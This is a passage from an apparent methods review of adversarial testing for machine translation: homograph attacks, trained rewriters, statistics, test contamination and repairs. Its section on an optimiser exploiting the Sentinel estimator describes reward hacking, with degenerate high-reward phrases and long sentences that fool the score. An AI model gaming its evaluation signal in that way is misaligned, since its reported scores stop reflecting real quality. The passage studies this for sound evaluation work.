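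Training for longer made the rewrites useless. The most common pair of neighbouring words was "go to" both in the original texts (29 occurrences) and after 2,000 training steps (30), but by step 3,500 it was "high high" (1,965). One original text was "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" At step 2,000, the rewrite was "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" At step 3,000, it was only "High-five" repeated, and COMET rated its translations lower than at any earlier step.

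Zogaj and colleagues therefore used the model from step 2,000, the last point before the text degenerated. By then the model was already reusing the phrases that were rewarded most, and "low key", "real deal" and "dead set" had joined the most common word pairs, with 27 or 28 occurrences each.

### When the optimiser exploits the estimator

Zogaj and colleagues also trained a version with Sentinel as the difficulty signal. It lowered the Sentinel score more than any other version did, from −1.56 to −2.01. But COMET rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66, so by that measure the rewrites were a little easier to translate than the originals.

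The rewrites suggest that this happened because this version tended to join several sentences into one very long one. A readability index that counts long words per sentence rose from 3.5 to 21.6, while the average text grew by only about 6%. A two-sentence passage about children buying anti-ageing products became one 56-word sentence. Its Sentinel score fell from −0.32 to −0.85, but the COMET scores for both translation systems rose.

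The estimator seems to have learned that long, winding text tends to be translated badly, which is often true of text that people write. The optimiser then produced long, winding text that wasn't hard to translate. This is the same kind of failure as "hot spring", except that the model taking the shortcut is the one meant to find other models' failures, and training produced the exceptions automatically.

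The result may exaggerate how easy it is to fool Sentinel-src-25. Nobody rated the translations of these rewrites by hand, so the evidence is a disagreement between two automatic measures, and COMET could be the one that is wrong. The paper's list of models also gives the estimator as "sentinel-ref-mqm", which suggests a version trained on reference translations, not the source-text version that ATO used.

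ATO shows the same problem with a different model, though. Its second phase minimises perplexity under Qwen, and by that measure the finished texts are as fluent as the originals (68.5 compared with 69.3), but human raters found them much less grammatical. When a program optimises an automatic score in this way, the score is no longer a trustworthy measure of the result, and the tester needs a different one, preferably human ratings.

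### Are the sentences too unnatural to matter?

A developer could object that failing on "it was my cable to assist you today" is not a serious fault, because nobody will ever ask for a translation of it. Both groups had people rate the English texts and their translations by NLLB, Kalikman and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 5 and Zogaj and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Texts | Grammar | Plausible or natural | Translation quality |
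|---|---|---|---|
| **Kalikman and colleagues** | | | |
| Originals | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Zero-shot baseline | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| ATO-Direct | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| **Zogaj and colleagues** | | | |
| Originals | 69.8 | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama before training | 74.8 | 64.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama after training | 67.1 | 60.0 | 41.3 |

Kalikman and colleagues describe their texts as somewhat less natural but still reasonably grammatical. That is generous, because a 2 on their scale means "major grammatical problems" and a 3 means noticeable ones. ATO-TwoPhase lowered the grammar rating by 1.6 points and the translation rating by only 0.4. With 25 seed texts, the margins of error for the translation ratings overlap, so even the 0.4-point drop is uncertain. People also rated the translations of the zero-shot texts as highly as those of the originals, although xCOMET had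 scored them much lower. Its scores may reflect odd English as much as bad translation. People did not rate the random replacements, which would have been the most useful comparison.

The objection is weaker for the trained Llama model. Ten native German speakers rated translations of its rewrites 15.2 points lower than translations of the originals, while the rewrites scored 2.6 points lower for grammar and 7.1 lower for naturalness. Zogaj and colleagues add that the worst-translated rewrites weren't consistently the least natural, with a correlation of 0.20 that was not statistically significant. With only 50 texts, the true correlation could still be 0.4, so the size of the fall in translation scores is the better argument. Their automatic judge, an untrained copy of the same Llama model, had rated the rewrites more natural than the originals, which is another reason to use human raters.

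A test can include some unnatural sentences, because people do write slang, headlines and clumsy English. But a competent reader must be able to work out what each sentence means, and an average naturalness rating doesn't show that for any particular sentence.

### What these methods leave out

All these methods are easier to apply to a commercial system than an attack built from training counts, because they need no training data, list of homographs or sense clusters. They can also find difficulties that nobody thought of, and they scale well. Xu and colleagues put the cost of a useful web search at $104, and a trained rewriter can process a whole test set in one pass.

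But the tester no longer knows why a sentence scores badly. The 2020 attack used counts to predict which wrong sense would appear, whereas a low COMET score for the sentence about Guinness and its mojo doesn't identify the error. The system might have translated an idiom piece by piece, mishandled unfamiliar slang, or made an unrelated mistake. COMET might also have underrated a good translation.

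A tester can still use the output as a source of ideas. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that the phrases their model overused may point to real weaknesses, though they didn't follow this up. A good phrase to start with would be "dead set". The tester could write natural sentences such as "She is dead set on leaving", pair them with versions that say "firmly set", and check whether only the first kind is mistranslated. The tester could then count how "dead" is translated in public parallel text, with and without "set" after it, to see whether a dataset artifact explains the errors.

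## Interpreting the results

Even after a tester has checked the sentences and the marking, a result such as "the attack succeeded on 24% of the sentences" describes only one system on one test set. Whether it also applies to other systems, everyday text or other homographs depends on how the tester chose the sentences and how many different words they cover.

### Do the same sentences fool another system?

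Emelin and colleagues compared the successful attacks on each pair of models in the same domain, using the whole pool of perturbed sentences. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sentences that fooled both models divided by the number that fooled at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They also trained a second Transformer in each domain with the same data and settings but a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights.

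| Models compared | Subtitles | News |
|---|---|---|
| Different architectures | 10.1% to 18.2% | 5.7% to 9.1% |
| Two Transformers with different random seeds | 25.2% | 12.4% |

The Jaccard index makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Suppose 1,000 sentences fool each of two Transformers and *x* sentences fool both. Then J = x / (2,000 − x). If J is 25.2%, *x* is about 400, so about 40% of the sentences that fool one Transformer also fool the other. The share is 22% for the news Transformers and 11% for the least similar pair of architectures.

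Some overlap would occur by chance. If each system fails on a share *p* of the sentences, independently of the other, both fail on p² of them and at least one fails on 2p − p². The expected index is therefore

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The thresholds in the paper's appendix imply that *p* was about 3% for subtitles and 0.7% to 1.2% for news. The index expected by chance would be about 1.5% for subtitles and at most 0.6% for news. Emelin and colleagues call the overlap between the two Transformers "remarkably low", and most of the failures are indeed different. But the second Transformer was about 13 times as likely to fail on a subtitle that the first had failed on as on an average one. Some of this may come from rare senses or unclear sentences, which are hard for any system. The comparison with chance is always necessary, because two systems that each failed on 40% of a set would have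 an index of 25% even if their failures were unrelated.

The overlap may also be lower because an attack counts only if the system translates the seed correctly. If the second Transformer translates "boot" as footwear with and without "large", it makes the same mistake as the first, but the sentence doesn't count as a successful attack on it.

Sentences that one system mistranslated can't be used to show that another is robust. The second system may translate them all correctly and still make just as many errors on other sentences. A failure is stronger evidence, since a single wrong translation of a fair sentence shows that the system can make that error. For comparing systems, it is better to choose sentences by a general rule, such as a high frequency difference, than to collect one system's failures. Even then, the tester has to run the set on every system, including retrained versions.

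### Selection counts against the system used for it

Suppose two Transformers are equally vulnerable, and a tester gives the second the 1,000 sentences that fooled the first. The second fails on about 400 of them, so it seems to make 60% fewer errors. This happens because the test set leaves out the 600 sentences that fool only the second.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect in English text classification. They used each of 18 models to filter four test sets, removing the examples that simple classifiers could label correctly from that model's internal representation of the text. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining examples. On one natural language inference set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.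 All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking when they were used as the filter, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, partly because filtering left their scores so close together.

Strong filters also kept more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Selecting examples that models get wrong thus tends to collect unclear sentences and wrong answer keys along with examples that reveal real weaknesses. The same should be true of translation tests, which is another reason to check successful attacks by hand.

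The Last Translation Benchmark accepted an example only if at most two of the ten systems that volunteers saw passed it, so those ten can't average much above 20%, however good they are. Zouhar and colleagues mark these systems in their results. With Gemma 4 as the verifier, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 15.7% of the examples and Kimi K3 passed 18.0%. Of these two, only DeepSeek was among the ten, so the selection alone could explain the small gap.

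### From a test score to a rate in use

Error rates on chosen sentences are usually much higher than the rates that users experience. To estimate the rate in use, a tester needs to know how common the triggering pattern is in the text that people actually translate, and how often the system fails on natural sentences that contain it:

overall error rate = f × e₁ + (1 − f) × e₀

Here *f* is the share of sentences with the pattern, *e₁* is the error rate on a random sample of those sentences, and *e₀* is the error rate on a random sample of the rest. A program can compute *f* without translating anything.

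Suppose a company translates a million sentences a month, and 2,000 of them contain a homograph directly after an adjective that strongly favours one of its senses, as in "hot spring". Most of these will be harmless, because a hot spring usually is a water source. A bilingual reader checks 400 of the 2,000, chosen at random, and finds the homograph mistranslated in 12, or 3%, so the pattern accounts for about 60 errors a month. Applying the adversarial set's 24% error rate to the 2,000 sentences would have given 480. Checking 400 sentences from the whole million wouldn't have helped, because on average fewer than one would contain the pattern.

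The 3% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 34 to 103 errors a month. This interval uses Wilson's formula, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends. The more common interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in the paper's simulations with 100 questions, instead of the intended 95%. It also shrinks to zero width when the tester finds no errors, whereas Wilson's interval for no errors in 100 sentences runs from 0% to 3.7%.

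The shortcut may not have caused all 60 errors. To find out how many it caused, the tester can remove or replace the adjective in the 12 mistranslated sentences and see which translations become correct.

### Ten thousand sentences may rest on ten words

Emelin and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 sentences per homograph in their final sets of 10,000, so a set could contain as few as ten homographs. They don't report the actual number. The invented results below, with 1,000 test sentences per word, show why that number matters.

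| Homograph | Failures, system A | Failures, system B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 15% | 11% | 4 |
| boot | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| case | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| change | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| date | 8% | 6% | 2 |
| letter | 10% | 9% | 1 |
| note | 45% | 40% | 5 |
| record | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| seal | 20% | 17% | 3 |
| spring | 62% | 55% | 7 |
| **Average** | **20%** | **17%** | **3** |

If all 10,000 sentences were independent, the standard error for system A would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be 19.2% to 20.8%. But a system tends to succeed or fail on sentences about the same word together, so this interval is too narrow. If the set had contained another word like "change" instead of "spring", the average would have been 14%.

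Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is essentially

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over words of (failures on the word − failures expected at the average rate)²)

System A fails 620 times on "spring", compared with 200 at the average rate, so this word contributes 420² to the sum. The result for all ten words is 6.0 points, 15 times the naive figure. Miller found a ratio of about 3 on a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

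The tester can get an interval by resampling the words, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw ten words at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average their failure rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For system A, this gives roughly 9% to 33%. The design effect also shows the problem. *GYROval* (2026) gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where *m* is the number of sentences per word and ρ measures how similar the results for the same word are. In the example, ρ is about 0.225 and the design effect is about 225, so the 10,000 sentences provide only as much information as about 44 independent ones.

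Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also understate the uncertainty in small tests, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. The best remedy is to test more homographs. If the same 10,000 sentences covered 100 homographs with a similar spread of failure rates, the interval would be about 16% to 24%.

All this assumes the tester wants to generalise to other homographs. If the tester is interested only in these ten words, the narrow interval is more accurate. The wide interval also requires the ten words to be a random sample of homographs, which they wouldn't be if the tester had picked those with the highest counts.

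To compare two systems on the same sentences, the tester should resample the differences between their scores rather than each system's scores separately. System B's average of 17% is well inside system A's interval, but B does at least as well as A on every word. Resampling the differences in the last column gives an interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.3 points, so B is probably better on words like these.

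Language models add another source of chance, because they can translate the same sentence differently each time. Miller suggests averaging several answers to each question and treating the average as one result. In an example where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variance. With only ten words, repeats would make almost no difference.

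### When the test is in the training data

A system can also score well because it saw the test during training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect on translation under controlled conditions. They searched their training text for the test examples and removed the roughly 10% they found from the tests. They then trained clean models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and continued training from intermediate checkpoints with parts of the WMT23 test mixed in.

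Adding test sentences paired with their translations to the training data raised BLEU on that test by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. WMT24, which was not leaked, served as a control, because good training examples should raise scores there too. The gain on the leaked test was up to 26 points larger than the gain on WMT24, so most of it was not a real improvement in translation. Adding only the source sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect. Each condition had only one training run, so the small differences are uncertain, and nobody knows how far the results apply to much larger models.

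These results suggest that a tester could publish the English sentences but keep the translations, word lists and verification rules private. Publishing the translations in a separate file would not be enough to prevent inflated scores. When Kocyigit and colleagues put the sources and translations into the training text as separate, unpaired examples, scores still rose more than with translations alone.

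Rewording a leaked test doesn't reliably stop a model from recalling the answers. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a language model whose training data included FLORES, a widely used translation test. Bloomz scored near zero when translating other English text into Tamil. But it still scored about 62 BLEU when translating paraphrased Vietnamese sentences from FLORES into Tamil, evidently because it recalled the Tamil translations. Replacing all the names in the sentences lowered its scores by 10 to 20 points. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a way to detect memorisation, but a model reportedly not trained on FLORES also lost about 10 points. Some drop is inevitable because they still scored the output against the original translations, which contain the old names.

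Memorisation is a particular problem for tests that add one adjective to a public sentence. A model that has memorised the translation of the sentence about the driver and the flowers may write *Kofferraum* with or without "large", and so pass the test even if it has learned the shortcut.

*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) rewrites test sentences more thoroughly and provides new reference translations. It adapts 200 FLORES sentences to each of 27 combinations of language and place, changing names and local details but keeping the sentence structure. Of the 32 open models tested on translation into English, 30 had average BLEU scores that changed by less than 2.5 points. The other two, Aya Expanse 8B and Seed-X, lost 8.9 and 9.7 points. Neither inserted the original names and details noticeably more often than other models did, so there is no direct sign that they had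 memorised the text. Chen and colleagues think they may have overfitted to the style and structure of FLORES. In a check of Chinese sentences set in China, Seed-X and one of the Qwen models each made 21 errors, but Seed-X's BLEU score was 4.5 points higher.

A tester can avoid most of these problems by keeping the whole set closed or by renewing it regularly. However, outsiders can't check a closed set, and the company that runs a commercial system still receives the English sentences. Zouhar and colleagues plan further releases of their benchmark and will keep updating the systems that volunteers try to defeat. Because the volunteers will face stronger systems, their new examples may be harder, so a lower score on a later release need not mean that a system has become worse. A tester can check how much harder the later release is by running the same version of a system on both releases.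 Perturbed sentences are easier to renew because a program can apply the same rules to seed sentences written after the system's training data were collected.

### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge a result.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the builder used weights, scores, outputs or training data, and from which systems |
| Selection rule | How many candidates there were, how the builder chose among them, and any limit per word |
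| Random control | The failure rate on randomly chosen candidates with the same kind of change |
| Human error rate | How often people misread the test sentences, with a separate figure for the successful attacks |
| Results by word | The number of sentences and failures for each homograph, and an interval from resampling the words |
| Results by random seed | The rate for each training run or, for a commercial system, the version, the date and the variation between repeated translations |
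| Unclassified outputs | The share of translations that the marking couldn't decide |
| Publication | When the sentences and answers became public, if they did |

The 2020 paper describes the access, the selection rule and the random control, and gives the human error rate for the whole sample. It does not report results by word, a separate success rate for the second Transformer or the share of translations left unclassified.

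## Retraining against a shortcut and testing the repair

If a system mistranslates "the hot spring of 1988", a developer can add that phrase to the training data with its correct translation. This will probably fix that error, but it may not help with other ambiguous words such as "boot" or "bat". Researchers tried several more general repairs between 2021 and 2023. Most target a system's tendency to choose a word's most common sense, which is a different fault from following a misleading neighbour such as "hot".

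### Adding sense labels during fine-tuning

Campolungo and colleagues fine-tuned a small, already trained Transformer with extra information about word senses. Their example is "The energy comes from a distant plant". In January 2022, Google Translate and DeepL both translated "plant" into Italian as *pianta*, the organism. To label senses in the training data, the researchers ran EWISER on both languages and kept only senses that the English noun shares with its human translation. A translation with *impianto*, an industrial plant, rules out the organism sense.

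The model then learned from each sentence *x* with and without the labels. With *y* as the human translation, the loss was

−log P(y | x) − log P(y | x with labels) + KL(P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x with labels))

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the labels make no difference to the model's probabilities. It therefore pushes the model to infer the information in the labels from the plain sentence, so users don't have to supply labels.

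| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on natural sentences with a high bias score | 12.27% | 11.23% |
| Successful attacks with an added adjective | 4.48% | 4.21% |
| DiBiMT accuracy, German | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| DiBiMT accuracy, Spanish | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| BLEU on ordinary news, German | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The second row is important because the other repairs described below have results only for natural or dictionary sentences, but it is weak evidence. If Campolungo and colleagues used all 10,000 sentences of the 2020 set, the repair prevented only 27 errors. They trained each version once, and a different random seed might change the result by as much. They attribute the small effect to the artificial sentences, some of which are clumsy English. But the two error rates fell by similar proportions, 8% and 6%, so the small effect may not need explaining.

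As a control, they fine-tuned another copy with randomly chosen senses as labels. It did worse than the original model on both sets, so the content of the labels matters. But random labels are misleading as well as uninformative, and blank labels would have shown whether training on two versions of each sentence helps by itself.

### Changing the training text

In *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation*, Iyer, Barba and colleagues (2023) intervened earlier, in the first stage of training. An existing method replaces some words in a sentence with dictionary translations and trains the model to recover the original sentence or produce its translation. For an ambiguous word, the method picks a translation at random. Iyer and colleagues instead used a program to identify the word's sense, then took a translation of that sense from BabelNet. The model trained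 with the older method translated "edge", in the sense of an advantage, as *margine* (border), while the new model correctly used *vantaggio*.

On DiBiMT, accuracy rose from 15.34% to 17.65% for Italian verbs and stayed about the same for nouns. On ordinary text, the average score for translation out of English rose from 24.4 to 25.6 on spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU. These scores are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than a single comparison. Hindi and Farsi, where BabelNet had no translation for 45% of the identified senses, showed no gain.

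The new method also changed the dictionary, so better sense choices may not explain the whole gain. With the same dictionary, using a more accurate program to identify senses raised the score from 24.9 to 25.3. That suggests the senses matter, but the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

A developer can also add sentences that contain the missing senses. Hangya, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Machine Translation of Rare and Unseen Word Senses*, found them in German text that had no English translation:

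1. Take an English sentence with an ambiguous noun, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river.
2. Use XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to find German sentences with a matching word in a similar context, such as *Ich gehe am Ufer entlang*.
3. Replace *Ufer* with a marker, translate the sentence into English automatically, and put "bank" where the marker appears. This gives "I walk along the bank".
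4. Fine-tune the system on the original data plus the new pairs.

Without the marker, the automatic translation might say "shore", which would teach the system nothing about "bank".

To test this, they removed the rarest sense of each test word from the training data. The repair raised F1 on these unseen senses from 17.1 to 34.8 and BLEU on the whole test set from 25.5 to 25.7. For example, the repaired system translated "watch" in "the soldiers of the watch" as *Wache* instead of *Uhr*, a timepiece. They also give one less convincing example of a new error, in a sentence about someone asleep on "a mossy bank". The repaired system wrote *Ufer*, while the original system and the human translator wrote *Bank*, a bench. An English mossy bank is normally a slope, so the human translation may be wrong.

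### Rare senses at the expense of common ones

Martelli and colleagues encourage developers to try adding examples of rare word senses to the training data, but warn that this could harm the translation of common ones. They didn't test this. The warning is reasonable because the common meaning is often the best guess when the context is uninformative.

Suppose "spring" means the season (German *Frühling*) in 900 of 1,000 training sentences and the metal device (*Feder*) in the other 100. "Long" describes "spring" in 1% of the season sentences and 3% of the device sentences. "Long spring" then means the season 9 times and the device 3 times, so *Frühling* is the better guess. If the developer rebalances the data to 500 sentences for each sense, the counts become 5 and 15, and the system learns to prefer *Feder*. But *Frühling* is still the better guess for users' text, because users still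 write about the season nine times as often as the device.

The invented results below show how such a repair can look successful.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the common sense | 98% | 93% |
| Accuracy on the rare sense | 50% | 75% |
| Challenge set (20% common, 80% rare) | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary text (90% common, 10% rare) | 93.2% | 91.2% |

The score on the challenge set rises by 19 points, but users get more mistranslations than before. With a 25-point gain on the rare sense and a 5-point loss on the common one, the repair reduces errors only if the rare sense makes up more than 5 / (5 + 25), or about 17%, of the word's uses.

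A second experiment by Hangya and colleagues may show the same effect. They removed most of the training sentences that contained the ambiguous words, without changing the proportions of the senses, and then applied their repair. F1 rose by 11.5 points for senses that account for less than 20% of a word's uses, and by 3.5 points for those between 20% and 40%. These two groups contain about 9,100 of the 25,300 test cases, so their gains alone should have raised the overall F1 by roughly 3 points. It rose by only 1.3, which suggests that translation of the common senses got worse. The evidence is weak, because F1 scores don't average exactly and the published counts fit poorly with the scores from the first experiment. BLEU didn't reveal any such decline, since it rose slightly, from 25.0 to 25.1.

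Rebalancing the senses also does little to fix the "hot spring" problem. In the invented counts used earlier, doubling the season sentences would raise the number that pair "hot" with the season from 20 to 40, still far below the 180 that pair it with the water source. To break the link, a developer has to add sentences in which "hot" describes the season.

### Repairs for language models

With a language model, examples in the prompt can replace retraining. In *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023) used a program to identify the sense of the most ambiguous word in each test sentence. They searched European Parliament text for translated sentences with the same sense and put up to five in the prompt. On the Spanish part of DiBiMT, this raised the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ to 71.3%, from 68.6% with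 five random examples. For the much smaller LLaMA 7B, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 54.5%.

The examples show how human translators rendered the same sense, so they will often contain the right Spanish word. That makes them similar to the verification rules that Zouhar and colleagues put into prompts. The method depends heavily on the program that identifies the sense, because the examples will mislead the model if that program is wrong.

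The same researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on 100,000 sentence pairs. They chose half of the pairs because they contained words with many senses, and half because they contained words used in rare senses. They used FLORES to check how well the models translated ordinary text, but left out BLOOMZ because it had already been trained on FLORES.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | DiBiMT accuracy, before and after | spBLEU on FLORES, before and after |
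|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Spanish | 49.8% → 63.3% | 23.9 → 27.4 |
| Alpaca, Italian | 45.2% → 59.6% | 23.3 → 29.2 |
| BLOOM, Spanish | 55.7% → 57.9% | 24.0 → 28.7 |
| BLOOM, Italian | 28.8% → 37.7% | 10.0 → 20.9 |
| BLOOMZ, Spanish | 60.9% → 60.4% | – |
| BLOOMZ, Italian | 40.7% → 39.7% | – |

These results show no sign of a trade-off, but ordinary translation improved so much that the models may simply have become better translators. The main results don't include a comparison with fine-tuning on 100,000 random pairs from the same source, which would show how much the choice of ambiguous sentences contributed. BLOOMZ improved only when the researchers used DiBiMT to decide which saved version of the model to keep. Its accuracy then rose to 61.6% in Spanish and 44.7% in Italian, but these scores aren't a fair measure of the model because they come from the same test used to select it.

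*Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context* (Rippeth, Carpuat and colleagues, 2023) gives a conventional system more context by putting five or ten keywords from the same document before each sentence, in both training and use. For instance, putting "finance money vault" before "I went to the bank after lunch" should lead the system to translate "bank" as a financial institution. The best version raised F1 on ambiguous words from 68.1 to 68.5 and left BLEU almost unchanged. The keywords could help when a sentence is too vague on its own, but they are also likely attractors, so the method encourages a system to rely on associated words and could make the system easier to mislead.

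Newer language models can reason before they translate, which might help them use the "of 1988" that follows "spring". In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested four models with reasoning on and off, and all four had lower average scores with it on. On xCOMET, scaled here from 0 to 100, Claude 4 Opus fell from 80.4 to 80.1 and DeepSeek-R1 from 78.7 to 74.9. The reasoning mostly went through the text piece by piece and seldom included a different translation.

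Rajaee and colleagues then fine-tuned one of these models, Command A Reasoning, on 28,000 examples of a more useful procedure, in which the model writes a draft, corrects its meaning, improves its style and produces a final version. The model's score rose from 77.3 to 82.0. Fine-tuning on the same final translations without the reasoning gave 81.5, so most of the gain came from the translations. They didn't test ambiguous words separately, and a single wrong sense may not affect the score on a general metric. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a benefit from reasoning when a translation depends on context, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the kind of text. The models in both studies are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

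### Telling a removed shortcut from a memorised test

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a system on sentences like "the hot spring of 1988", and its score on such sentences improves. The system may have learned to use the year, memorised the sentences, or learned the opposite shortcut of writing *Frühling* whenever "hot spring" appears. Different test sentences can distinguish these explanations.

| Test sentences | Example | What errors would suggest |
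|---|---|---|
| Homographs left out of the fine-tuning | "Large boot", about a car | The system learned only the words it practised on |
| New attractors for the same homograph | "This first spring, he planted another tree" | It learned only about "hot" |
| Sentences where the old rule was right | "We bathed in the hot spring" | It learned the opposite shortcut |
| A different regularity | "It" in German, or the gender of a nurse | The repair doesn't extend to other shortcuts, or has made them worse |
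| Random ordinary sentences with the homographs | Any natural use of "spring" | The repair harmed common senses |

The developer should choose the held-out homographs at random before starting, for example 30 of the 101 nouns from the 2020 study. Removing them only from the test sentences isn't enough, because the repair may also collect training examples for them. None of the studies above reports results for homographs deliberately left out. Hangya and colleagues could have made a small comparison of this kind, since their automatic word list missed 25 of the 206 test words. They also used the English side of the test set to search for new training sentences. This didn't reveal the correct translations, but it selected training sentences similar to those in the test, so the gain may be smaller on other text.

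A lower attack success rate can also be misleading. A repaired system that mistranslates more seed sentences gives the attack fewer chances to succeed, so the developer should report accuracy on the seeds and on the perturbed sentences separately. Accuracy also shows whether the system has learned a better rule or has only stopped relying on the shortcut, as happened with Emelin and Sennrich's models after fine-tuning on balanced pronoun sentences.

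To separate the effect of the repair from that of extra training, the developer can fine-tune a second copy of the system on the same number of random sentence pairs. Both copies should translate all the test sentences, including the ordinary ones. General text contains too few uses of any one homograph to reveal a small loss, so each ordinary sentence should contain one of the homographs, with each sense as common as it is in real use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point fall in the invented example, the developer would need at least 1,400 such sentences, translated both before and after the repair.
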